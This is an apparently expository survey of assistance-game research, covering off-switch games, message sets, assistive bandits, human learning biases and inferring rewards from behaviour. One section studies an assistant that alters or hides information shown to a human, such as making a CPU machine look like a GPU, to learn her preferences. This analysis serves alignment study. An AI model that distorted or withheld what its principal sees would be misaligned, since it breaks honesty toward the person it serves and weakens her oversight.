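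The theorem also covers the original off-switch game. If the human could state the value of the action, the assistant would not need to wait for her, so the case for deference in that game depends partly on the assumption that she cannot write down her utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* studies a game in which she can tell the assistant much more, by sending both her preferences over the possible acts and a shutdown command. It begins with a version in which the assistant cannot defer.

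In this model, deferring to a person can be worthwhile because she cannot say what she knows. If the robot could receive a full report of what the cook smells, it could decide as well as she can, but without one, letting her decide may be the only way to use her sense of smell.

### An assistant that says more and asks less

Garber and colleagues show that the assistant should sometimes defer less when it can explain more to the human, or when she can explain less to it. Extra messages never lower the best payoff, since the players can ignore them, but they can make the assistant wait either more or less often.

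In the first example, the assistant sees A1, A2 or A3, and the human sees B1, B2, B3 or B4. Her four observations are equally likely, while A1 and A2 are rare and A3 is common. Each figure below is the payoff of acting multiplied by the probability of its column, so the figures can be added, and dividing a total by four gives the expected payoff.

| | A1 (rare) | A2 (rare) | A3 (common) |
|---|---|---|---|
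| B1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| B4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

(The published example has +1 in place of +1.5. With +1, the plan described below for two messages only ties with one that always waits, so the example does not quite prove the point. The small change breaks the tie.)

- **One message.** The assistant can tell her nothing, and its best plan is to wait every time. She allows the action only on B4, and the pair earns 30/4 = 7.5.
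- **Two messages.** The assistant waits on A1 and A2 and tells her which it has seen. She can now also allow the action on B1 in the first case and on B2 in the second. On A3 the assistant acts without asking. The total is 15 + 15 + 9.5 = 39.5, or about 9.9 on average.
- **Three messages.** The assistant reports exactly what it sees and waits every time. The pair earns 41.5/4, or about 10.4.

With two messages, if the assistant also waited on A3, she would have to use one message for two different observations. She would then answer less well in both cases, and the total would be 39. If A1 and A2 each have a probability of 5 percent, the assistant always waits with one message, waits 10 percent of the time with two, and always waits with three.

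### A human who says less and gets asked less

The second example varies the messages available to the human, and the assistant cannot send any. The human sees a number from 1 to 4, the assistant sees X, A, B, C or D, and all 20 combinations are equally likely.

| Value of acting | She sees 1 | She sees 2 | She sees 3 | She sees 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sees X | +10 | −30 | +10 | −30 |
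| Assistant sees A | +1 | +1 | −30 | −30 |
| Assistant sees B | +1 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Assistant sees C | −30 | −30 | +1 | +1 |
| Assistant sees D | −30 | −30 | +1 | −30 |

If she can say nothing, the assistant waits on X and shuts itself down on everything else. She allows the action on 1 and 3, and the pair earns 20/20 = 1. The assistant should not wait on B as well, because she cannot tell B from X and would allow the action on 3, at a loss of 30.

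Now suppose she has two messages. Her best use of them is to say whether her number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). If it is low, the assistant can act at once on A, where both low numbers are good, and wait on B, where she will allow the action if her number is 1 and refuse it if it is 2. C and D work the same way for high numbers. The pair now gets every gain in the table and avoids every loss, for a payoff of 26/20 = 1.3. The assistant waits 40 percent of the time, twice as often as when she has only one message.

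With four messages, she could report her number exactly, and the assistant would not need to wait. The next table also shows the best the pair could do if the assistant could not wait.

| Messages the human has | Best payoff without waiting | Best payoff with waiting | How often the assistant waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 40% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | never needs to |

The option of waiting is worth the difference between the two payoff columns, which is 1, then 0.3, then 0. In this game, deference does become more valuable as she becomes less able to report. How often the assistant defers is a poor guide to that value, because it defers less often when she has one message than when she has two.

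The two payoffs of 1 in the table are related. When the assistant has no messages of its own, doubling the human's message set always makes waiting unnecessary. She can include with each message the answer she would give if asked, and an assistant that would have waited can follow that answer instead. Waiting for her is therefore worth at most as much as one extra yes-or-no message from her.

### Hiding information to learn what she wants

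A human with no message set can still reveal something through her actions. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, one principle of assistance games is that human behavior is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. But a choice reveals only the preferences that are relevant to the available options. When Tong's warehouse game runs over many rounds, the robot learns the operator's values mainly from her overrides. As long as she trusts the robot and never overrides it, its belief about her values doesn't change.

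An assistant in this position could try to give the human a more revealing choice. Emmons and colleagues show that this can lead it to hide information from her, even though it shares her goals completely. They call an action observation-interfering if another available action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but give the human a strictly more informative signal. As before, one signal is strictly more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second, but not the reverse. Requiring the two actions to have the same effects rules out cases where she learns less only because the assistant was doing something useful.

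In one example, a programmer runs jobs on a shared cluster of computers. She picks one of two machines for her first job, and the assistant later picks a machine for her second. Some machines are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs), which come from either Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and slightly about the brand, but the assistant knows neither preference. Getting her favorite machine is worth 1 on the first job and 10 on the second.

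Suppose that both machines on offer for the first job are CPU machines, one of each brand, and that the assistant starts with no idea which way either preference goes. It can alter the list so that one of them looks like a GPU machine. The possibilities then come to:

- The assistant shows the true list and she picks her favorite brand: 1 + 5 = 6. The assistant learns her brand but has to guess about GPUs.
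- The assistant alters the list and she picks the type she prefers: 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. She gets her favorite brand only half the time, but the assistant learns what matters for the second job.
- The assistant shows the true list and she uses a code, such as taking the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs: 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.
- The assistant shows the true list and she can also send a message: 1 + 10 = 11. She picks her favorite brand and says which type she prefers.

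The assistant gains 4.5 by altering the list if the human picks what she likes best, but nothing if she plays optimally, because the code conveys the same information for the same sacrifice. Emmons and colleagues doubt that people would use such a code, since she would have to ignore her preferences among the machines in front of her. The assistant also has no reason to alter the list if she can state her preference, and then she doesn't have to give up her favorite brand.

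This trick might suit a person who cannot put her preferences into words, because she only has to choose. It can work even if she knows that the assistant sometimes alters the list, since picking the type she prefers is still her best choice as long as some offers really are between a GPU and a CPU. Emmons and colleagues speak of interference rather than deception for a related reason. A human who knows the assistant's policy becomes less certain about the world, but her beliefs remain correct on average. She still loses half a point, without knowing that her choice was answering a question about her preferences.

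Emmons and colleagues explain that an assistant might not simply ask because it has many decisions to make, and a question about each would be a burden. In this example, however, one question would be enough. The case for altering the list is strongest when the assistant has many preferences to learn, or when the human could not answer if asked.

### Two other motives for hiding information

The second motive is to pass on what the assistant knows, as when it removes incompatible packages from a list. Considered alone, this action hides information, but if the human knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and they prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this second sense. The assistant also doesn't need to remove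 packages if it can send her everything it knows. They add that reading messages takes time and that the two may not always understand each other, so the assistant could still have this motive in practice.

An assistant that knows nothing the human doesn't may have reason to reveal more to her. In another example, the assistant installs software that she needs for an experiment, and the installation works half the time. Running the experiment is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. If she can't tell which happened, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she skips it. If the assistant first turns error logging back on, she can run the experiment only when the software works, for an average of 0.5.

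The third motive comes from human error and can arise even when neither side has private information. Suppose a person has to choose between two options for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that only identifies the better option. After reading the summary, she expects the better option to be worth 4.

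A perfectly rational reader would choose correctly either way. A Boltzmann-rational human errs more when less is at stake. With β = 1 (here a higher β means a more reliable human), the results are:

| | Chance of picking the worse option | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1.8% | 3.928 |
| Full page, better option worth 7 | 0.1% | |
| Full page, better option worth 1 | 26.9% | |
| Full page overall | 13.5% | 3.862 |

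The full page makes her slightly more careful when much is at stake and far less careful when little is, so on balance the assistant does better to show her the summary if she is fairly reliable. If she is very erratic, the full page is better, at 3.71 against 3.52 for the summary when β = 0.5, because she makes enough serious mistakes to benefit from knowing when the stakes are high.

The Boltzmann formula gives the summary an advantage only because the summary hides the fact that the decision sometimes hardly matters. Emmons and colleagues describe the example in terms of how easy it is to misread a long document, which seems to fit everyday experience, but the formula takes no account of how long or complicated the page is. Whether people choose better when they do not know the stakes is an empirical question, and they call for tests with human subjects.

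### The product experiment

Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopping game to see how these motives trade off against the downside of hiding things. The game has five products, each with two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a product is worth the sum of its attributes. The human sees the first attribute of every product. The assistant sees the second attribute of some of them, and its only possible action is to hide products from her. She then chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann formula, using only the attribute she sees.

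The assistant always hides a fixed number of products, from none to four. It does best by hiding those with the lowest second attributes, counting any value it cannot see as 0.5. The researchers ran 30,000 simulated trials to estimate the average payoff in each setting.

In one set of simulations, the assistant saw two of the second attributes and β ranged from 0.01 to 100. When her choices were almost random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As she became more reliable, hiding products did more harm because it wasted what she knew. In another set, the assistant saw from zero to five attributes. When it saw none, every hidden product lowered the payoff. The more it saw, the more products it was worth hiding.

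For a human who always takes the best product she can see, the averages follow directly from the rules of the game:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no attributes | Assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If the human and the assistant could tell each other everything, they would always find the best product, worth about 1.48 on average. Hiding two or three products therefore recovers a little over half of what they lose by not talking. An assistant that hides four uses all of its own knowledge but none of hers, and does no better than one that hides nothing.

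### What a short message set leaves out

In all of these games, the human knows exactly what she would say if she had the messages to say it, and if she were given a longer list of messages, she would immediately use it perfectly. A cook who cannot describe a smell, by contrast, already has a whole language, and more words would not help her. A short message set is a good model of a narrow channel, such as an interface with two buttons or a conversation with no time for details, but it only imitates the effect of being unable to explain oneself.

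The model's distinction between saying and doing is also odd, because allowing or stopping an action is itself a yes-or-no signal. The silent human in the File Deletion Game can give this signal when the assistant waits, but not a moment earlier, even though she has already seen everything she will base it on. A cook with no words for the smell can usually still say "stop". If the human in the game could send one such word in advance, it would replace the off switch.

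She has to reason a lot even to use a narrow channel. In the four-number game, she has to work out that grouping 1 with 2 is better than grouping 1 with 3, which depends on the whole payoff table and on the assistant's plan. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how hard such problems can be when her actions are her only signals and she and the assistant start without a common language. The assistant's policy is like a menu that lists one response for each action she could take, and she picks the pair of action and response that suits her best. No efficient method can guarantee a menu that earns more than about 63 percent of the best possible reward, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

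Their algorithms for learning to play such games reach that 63 percent benchmark in the long run. The total shortfall grows with the number of rounds T, roughly as T to the power of 3/4, or as the square root of T if the human and the assistant agree on a codebook beforehand. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is 1,000 without a codebook and 100 with one. The human has to compute a plan for both players, while the assistant only has to learn which responses earn a reward after each of her actions. She is nearly the opposite of a person who acts well without being able to explain how.

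A closer model of that person would let her act more accurately than she reports. Suppose the computer owner always answers correctly when the assistant waits with modern code, but misreports her version number with probability ε. For ε up to 0.25, an assistant that relies only on her reports earns 2 − 3.5ε. The best plan relies on her reports for legacy code and waits with modern code, which earns 2 − ε. When ε is 0.1, the payoffs are 1.65 and 1.9.

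Deferring to her is now worth 2.5ε, and a larger vocabulary of messages would not remove this advantage, because she would still act better than she reports. But the assistant would need at least a rough idea of how much better, and it could not get this from her reports alone.

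## A human who finds out what is good only by trying

In every model so far, the human knows from the start what each outcome is worth to her, even if she cannot put it into words. But a cook with three recipes she has never made has to cook and eat each dish to find out whether she likes it. She may need to make each one more than once, because a single attempt can turn out better or worse than the recipe usually does. An assistant cannot learn her preferences just by watching her, because at first she does not know them either.

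### The multi-armed bandit

The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player faces several options that give rewards at different rates, and she doesn't know the rates. In each round she picks one option and sees its reward, but not what the others would have given. She has to divide her rounds between trying options she is unsure about and using the one that looks best.

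Say that recipes A, B and C turn out well 80, 50 and 50 percent of the time, and that a good dinner is worth 1 and a bad one 0. Regret measures what the cook loses by not knowing these rates in advance:

$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t})$$

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ_{a_t} is the average reward of the option she picks in round t. Twenty dinners of B or C add 20 × 0.3 = 6 to her regret. A bad dinner from recipe A adds nothing, because A is still the best option on average.

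A cook who settled on B would lose 0.3 every night, so her regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. A strategy is consistent if its regret per round falls to zero in the long run. The best strategies do better than that, and their regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of T. No strategy can beat this rate on every bandit, because a good recipe could always have turned out badly a few times by chance, so the cook has to keep rechecking occasionally.

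### An assistant that never tastes the food

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, add an assistant that stands between the human and the options. Each round has three steps:

1. The human proposes an option, based on what she has tried and how it turned out.
2. The assistant sees her proposal and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees which option it picked and experiences the reward. The assistant does not see the reward.

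The assistant aims to keep her regret low. It knows her strategy, the rule that turns her experience into proposals, but it has to infer the experience itself. By contrast, in the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human knows the reward parameter in every round and the assistant sees the reward.

An assistant can always copy the human's proposals, so a well-designed one never has to do worse than she would alone. It also can't beat the best possible player of an ordinary bandit, because it learns about the rewards only through her.

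### Helping an expert and helping a learner

Suppose first that the human already knows which option is best and only slips now and then. The assistant can serve whatever she has proposed most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair's expected regret then has a ceiling, however long they play:

$$E[R(T)]\le\sum_{i}\frac{d_i}{\left(\sqrt{p_{\text{best}}}-\sqrt{p_i}\right)^2}$$

The sum runs over the inferior options. For each one, d_i is how far its average reward falls short of the best option's, and p_i is the probability that she proposes it, while p_best is the probability that she proposes the best option. If the only recipes are A and B and the cook asks for A 70 percent of the time, the ceiling is about 3.6, while copying her would lose 90 in reward over 1,000 nights. Her slips are independent of one another, so they average out, and the recipe she has proposed most often is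 soon the right one.

A learner's proposals depend on what has happened to her so far, so her errors need not average out. An assistant can still help if she is noisily greedy, meaning she proposes the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The assistant sets aside some rounds for exploration, in which it serves each option regardless of what she proposes. These rounds become rarer but never stop. In all other rounds it serves her most frequent proposal. If the exploration rounds fell on the square numbers, they would take up 100 of the first 10,000 rounds, and their share would keep shrinking. Over time she tries every option often enough for her averages to approach the true values, so the best option becomes her most frequent proposal. The pair is therefore consistent, even if she would have explored too little alone.

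Without the exploration rounds, the assistant treats her as a noisy expert, and the pair can get stuck on a bad option permanently. Chan and colleagues prove this for a greedy learner, who always proposes the option with the best average so far, when she knows the value of only one of two options. Suppose her old recipe succeeds half the time, which she knows, and a new one would succeed 80 percent of the time, which she doesn't. She tries the new one first, and with probability 0.2 it fails. Its average is now 0, so she asks for the old recipe, and the assistant serves it (assuming that it breaks ties in favor of her latest proposal). She learns nothing more about the new one, so she asks for the old one every night from then on, and the assistant serves it. Each night they lose 0.3 successes on average compared with the new recipe. They get stuck this way at least a fifth of the time, so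 the average loss never falls below 0.06 per night.

She would have become stuck in the same way on her own. The assistant does not help, because it treats each repeated request as new evidence when all of them come from one bad dinner.

*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar loop in recommender systems. A user rejects an item that would suit her because her estimate of it is wrong, and by rejecting it she loses the chance to correct the estimate. The paper's system offers such a user two items at a time and observes only which one she takes. Over T rounds, its regret grows roughly as T to the power of ½ + γ, where γ is higher for users who learn more slowly. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 100 for a user who learns as fast as possible (γ = 0) and 1,000 for one with γ = ¼. At γ = ½, her estimates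 never settle on the truth, and regret grows in proportion to T.

### Win-stay-lose-shift

One of the simplest bandit strategies is win-stay-lose-shift. The cook proposes the same dish again after a good dinner, and one of the others at random after a bad one. She ignores everything before the last dinner, so she never settles on one dish. With recipes A, B and C, a cook who followed this rule alone would eat A only five nights in nine in the long run, and her regret over 1,000 nights would be about 133.

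With an assistant that knows her rule, however, she is an ideal partner. The assistant remembers what it served last. If she asks for the same dish again, the dinner was good, and if she asks for anything else, it was bad. Five rounds might go like this:

| Round | She proposes | The assistant infers | The assistant serves | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing yet | A | Good |
| 2 | A | A was good | B | Bad |
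| 3 | C | B was bad | A | Good |
| 4 | A | A was good | C | Bad |
| 5 | B | C was bad | A | |

By round 5 the assistant has the same record it would have if it had eaten the dinners itself, with two successes in two tries for A and one failure each for B and C. It can therefore follow any bandit strategy, including the best one. In round 5 it serves A even though she asks for B, which failed the only time she had it. Chan and colleagues prove that, when every reward is either 0 or 1, the right assistant paired with this learner matches the lowest regret any player could achieve in an ordinary bandit.

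Her proposals are useful here as reports on the last dinner, but have almost no value as decisions. A human who proposed one fixed option after every good dinner and another after every bad one would help just as much. This method also depends on the rewards being so simple. The assistant can learn from her staying or shifting whether a dinner was good, but not how good it was on a scale of one to ten. The method works best when the assistant can overrule her. If the two take turns choosing, she gets the random dish she asks for after a bad dinner, so reporting one bad dinner can lead to another.

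### Good performers and informative ones

A human who does well alone is therefore not always the easiest to help. What the assistant needs is information about which option is best, and Chan and colleagues put a lower limit on how much. They use mutual information, which here is the number of bits by which her proposals reduce the uncertainty about the best option. Suppose there are N options, each equally likely to be the best, and the assistant picks a wrong one in round t with probability at most f(t). Then

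$$I(j^*;h_1,\dots,h_t)\ge(1-f(t))\log_2 N-1$$

where j* is the best option and h₁ to h_t are her proposals so far. With 16 options and an error rate of 10 percent, her proposals must carry at least 2.6 of the 4 bits it takes to name the best option. With four options, they must carry at least 0.8 of 2 bits. With two options the right-hand side is never above zero, so the bound imposes no requirement at all.

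How much she conveys depends on the assistant's choices as well as her strategy, because she cannot convey anything about a dish it never lets her try. An assistant that always serves its current best guess therefore cannot achieve logarithmic regret.

A learner who chooses well can even reveal less about what her options are worth. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) study an observer who can't intervene and tries to estimate the value of each option from a learner's choices. They prove that the observer's error for an option cannot shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tries it, so halving the error takes at least four times as many tries. A skilled learner drops poor options early, which leaves the observer with little evidence of how poor they are. If a learner instead samples at random for a fixed period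 and then commits to whichever option did best, her choices show which option that was but not how much better it did than the others.

An observer may also recover her opinion of the options rather than their true value. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) shows how to calculate a learner's current estimates of the gaps in value between options from how often she picks each one. The method works only while she is still exploring. Once she picks the same option nearly every time, a small gap and a large one lead to the same behavior.

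Choices are a slow source of information. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), a user accepts a recommendation unless she is confident that something else is better, and she learns its value only by accepting. A system that sees only her acceptances and rejections needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ to find her best option with error probability δ. If it saw the rewards, it would need a number proportional to the logarithm of 1/δ. Cutting the error probability from 1 percent to 0.1 percent thus takes about ten times as many rounds when the system sees only her choices, and one and a half times as many when it sees the rewards.

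### Experiments with simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested their results on a bandit with four options and 50 rounds, using simulated humans. They trained a neural network to assist each of five kinds of learner:

- **ε-greedy** picks the option with the best average so far 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random.
- **Win-stay-lose-shift** follows the rule above.
- **Thompson sampling** picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given her experience.
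- **Upper credible limit** favors options that might still turn out well, with some noise. Psychologists have used it to model people.
- **The Gittins index** is close to the best possible strategy.

Assistance helped the first four. The assisted win-stay-lose-shift learner had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone. Across versions of these strategies, the more information the first five proposals carried about the best option, the lower the regret tended to be with assistance (a correlation of −0.82). Learners who behaved less randomly were generally easier to help.

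The researchers then gave each learner an assistant trained for someone else. The table gives the change in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with no assistance.

| How she learns | Assistant assumes the right strategy | Assistant assumes a noisy expert | Assistant assumes another learning strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 | −2.20 to −0.11 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | −2.21 to +0.94 |
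| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 | −1.53 to +0.66 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 | −1.19 to +2.51 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 to −0.28 |

Treating a learner as a noisy expert left her worse off than no help in four cases out of five. An assistant that knows she is learning can still fail to help if it is wrong about how she learns. The ε-greedy learner gained only from the assistant that modeled her strategy correctly. The assistant for the Gittins learner lowered the reward of every other learner except the upper-credible-limit one. The assistant for the ε-greedy learner was the most adaptable, helping all four learners who had room to improve. The loss in the bottom row of the second column comes from imperfect training, since that assistant could have copied the learner.

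In a separate test, the researchers estimated the options' success rates from only five choices by each learner. For three of the five learners, wrongly assuming that the learner was a noisy expert made the estimate worse than if they had seen no choices at all.

In another version of the game, the assistant moves first and either picks an option itself or lets the human pick. It sees her choices only when it lets her act, so it has to give up control to learn what she prefers. The trained assistants' behavior had three phases. They first picked a range of options so that she could form an opinion, then let her choose to see which one she favored, and then picked that option until the end. When the researchers trained an assistant for a human who knew the best option from the start, the first phase disappeared. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) describes a related trade-off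 for algorithms that choose what information to show a person. An algorithm can make the most of what the person knows now, or give her chances to learn, which takes longer but can lead to better decisions later.

### How people play

All of these learners are computer programs, which Chan and colleagues call a major limitation. Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026), in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, recorded how 258 people chose between two decks of cards whose payout rates drifted over time. On average, people stayed with a deck after 93.3 percent of wins but left it after only 39.2 percent of losses, and nobody strictly followed win-stay-lose-shift. If wins and losses were equally common, the choice to stay or leave by a person with these averages would convey about 0.12 bits per round about whether she had just won, compared with a full bit under strict win-stay-lose-shift.

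Their participants also seemed to use a simpler rule than most bandit strategies. They left a deck when its value fell below some threshold, and mostly ignored how good the other deck was. Only 3 of the 258 clearly compared the two decks. A model based on this threshold rule fit their choices better than standard learning models, which compare the options. An assistant that assumed the human was comparing options could therefore go wrong in the way the table describes.

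An earlier experiment found that algorithms that performed better alone did not always lead to better team performance either. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 52 people played slot machines for 30 rounds while an algorithm suggested which one to pick. One algorithm had an average regret of 23 when it played alone and another had 36, yet people did about equally well with either. A third had a regret of 22 alone, almost the same as the first, but its teams beat the first algorithm's teams by 6 points. People switched to the algorithm's suggestion only about once per game, and the suggestions seemed to work by changing what people chose later.

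### A learner who misreads her own experience

The human in the assistive bandit does not know in advance what anything is worth, so she does not start as a utility oracle. But she becomes one after each dinner, because she perceives each reward immediately and without error. The assistant's methods depend on this, since win-stay-lose-shift reveals the last reward perfectly only if she perceived it correctly.

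*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) models a human who feels losses more strongly than gains and overrates small probabilities, so she tends to avoid risky options. The assistant knows the form of this bias and sees a label for each kind of outcome, but not its value to her. It estimates the values that would explain her choices, then uses them to choose without the bias. Where the risky option was better, the assistant raised her average return from 82.0 to 84.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, while an unbiased player earned 100.4. Where the safe option was better, the assistant lowered her return from 161.4 to 159.2, because her caution had been helping her.

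In that model, the assistant knows what kind of bias to look for. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an assistant could discover a bias by watching the human. They first consider a human who perceives a good outcome as good with probability u and a bad one as good with probability v. With u = 0.9 and v = 0.2, for example, success rates of 80 and 50 percent look to her like 76 and 55 percent. Her choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose options really succeed at the rates she perceives, so the assistant cannot tell the two apart however long it watches.

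This matters less for an assistant that only has to find the best option, because the perceived rates are in the same order as the true ones as long as u is larger than v. The cook in the example would still come to prefer the better recipe, but she would need more dinners to be sure of it.

Confirmation bias is more harmful, because what she perceives depends on what she already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more highly she thinks of an option, the less likely she is to notice when it fails. In one version that fits their definition, a cook who believes that a recipe works 90 percent of the time has only a 1 percent chance of recognizing a bad dinner. They prove that such a learner can stay with an inferior option forever, even if she uses Thompson sampling, which achieves logarithmic regret without the bias. The exploration rounds that rescue a greedy learner may not help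 her, because they rely on her averages approaching the truth, and the bias may prevent that.

It is not yet known whether an assistant could detect this bias just by watching. Biechy and colleagues show that an assistant can detect it by making the person's favorite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person eventually gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. For the cook, this test would mean spoiled dinners. Inferring the bias from a model fitted to her behavior is less disruptive but can mislead. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) reports that a standard learning model, when fitted to the choices of a simulated unbiased learner, showed the same confirmation bias that researchers commonly find in people.

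People may also need help forming a preference. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Each person needed examples or an explanation before they could answer about at least one feature. After seeing examples, they could state a preference 85 percent of the time. The researchers then tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated users of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it had the user's full preferences, but the pair succeeded only 27.6 percent of the time when the user had to discover them in conversation. In that second condition, no model exceeded 56 percent in any product category. However, each simulated user has one right item from the start, and her preferences never change once she has formed them.

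The learners in these models find out more about their options but do not get better at using them. Recipe A succeeds 80 percent of the time, however much the cook practices.

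## Skilled action without a stated reward

A skilled cook makes a better sauce than a beginner who has the same ingredients and stove and wants the same dinner. An assistance game can represent her skill as fewer errors, as actions that only she can take, or as better choices among actions that the assistant could also take. Each representation gives the assistant a different reason to let her act.

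### Three ways to put skill into a game

The usual way to model a more skilled human is to raise β, the reliability of a Boltzmann-rational human, since a higher β means fewer errors. Suppose a robot can make a thick or a thin sauce equally well, believes the human is equally likely to want either, and gets a reward of 10 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. If the robot chooses, its expected reward is 5. If it lets her choose, she picks the wrong sauce with probability 1/(1 + e^(10β)), which is 27 percent at β = 0.1 and 0.7 percent at β = 0.5, so the expected reward is 7.3 or 9.9. But once the robot knows that she wants a thick sauce, it can get 10 by itself, and her reliability gives it no further reason to defer.

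CIRL can also represent skill, because it gives the human and the robot separate lists of actions. If only the cook can whisk, and an unwhisked sauce is worth 4 instead of 10, the robot should leave her room at the stove even when it knows exactly what she wants. But it still doesn't need her judgment about when to whisk, because both players know what whisking does, and a robot that knew her reward could work out when she should do it.

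The third way concerns timing. Suppose the cook and the robot can both take the pan off the heat, but the sauce is worth 10 only if one of them does so at the right minute, which is equally likely to be any of five. A robot with only a timer gets it right one time in five and earns 2 on average. A cook who gets it right 80 percent of the time earns 8 on average. Even if the robot is certain what she wants, it should leave the pan to her until it has a sensor or method that lets it choose the right minute more than 80 percent of the time.

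The last case, in which the cook has better timing than the robot, is closest to what people ordinarily mean by skill. CIRL cannot represent it, because a robot that knew θ could compute the right minute itself. To represent it, a model must give the cook a cue that the robot can't observe, or limit what the robot knows about sauces or how well it can plan.

### Inferring a reward from skilled behavior

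If a skilled person has not stated her reward, an assistant can try to infer it from what she does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, quotes an early argument that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behavior than a list of what the person does in every situation. A reward function can also carry over to a new setting, such as a different stove, where copying her movements might fail.

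The inference usually works by Bayes' rule. Suppose a cook takes the pan off early, which is worth 2 to her if she wants a soft custard and 0 if she wants a firm one. Leaving it on is worth the reverse. With β = 1, she would take it off early 88 percent of the time if she wanted soft custard and 12 percent if she wanted firm. An assistant that started at 50–50 would therefore now assign soft custard a probability of 88 percent. If it instead assumed that she usually picks the worse action (β = −1), the same observation would make firm custard 88 percent likely. The conclusion depends on how competent the assistant assumes she is.

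Her reward remains ambiguous even if she is known to be an expert. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that expert behavior identifies a reward only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. For example, ignoring discounting, we could add 3 points to her reward whenever she reaches a state with chopped onions and subtract 3 whenever she leaves it. Her plans would still rank in the same order, so she would cook in the same way. An assistant can reduce this ambiguity by watching an expert in enough different environments.

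### One behavior, many pairs of reward and competence

Watching in more environments does not help when the assistant doesn't know how competent the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a human by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all her skill and all her biases. A pair explains her policy π if

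$$p(R)=\pi$$

They prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. The result holds even if the assistant knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

A cook nearly always takes the sauce off when it has thickened, but occasionally leaves it too long. The table starts with the explanation most people would give for her behavior, then applies three extreme pairs from the paper to her.

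| Her competence | Her reward | What an assistant that believed this would do |
|---|---|---|
| Good, with occasional slips | A thick, unburnt sauce | Make that sauce and avoid her slips |
| None: she acts the same way whatever she wants | Every outcome is worth 0 | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Perfect: she takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Copy her exactly, slips included |
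| Perfectly wrong: she takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what she does |

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that explains π lets us compute π by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The three extreme pairs consist of π and a short extra instruction, so they are close to that minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation has to be longer because it also separates what she wants from what she gets wrong. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to a pair's length, so "skilled and wants this" is about as simple as "perfectly wrong and wants the opposite".

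The argument requires a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single symbol. The result is serious for assistance because, for any policy the assistant adopts, it loses at least half as much as it possibly could under some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to supply "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation can replace them. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they seem to share many of these assumptions.

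A fixed β and knowledge of how a bandit player learns are both assumptions of this kind. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes to get the missing information from tasks whose rewards the researchers already know. They could ask the cook to make sauces to other people's specifications, record what she does, and train a model to infer the reward from her behavior. This suits someone who cannot explain her skill, because she only has to cook. But it assumes she makes the same kinds of mistakes when she cooks for herself.

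### Doing a task well and teaching it

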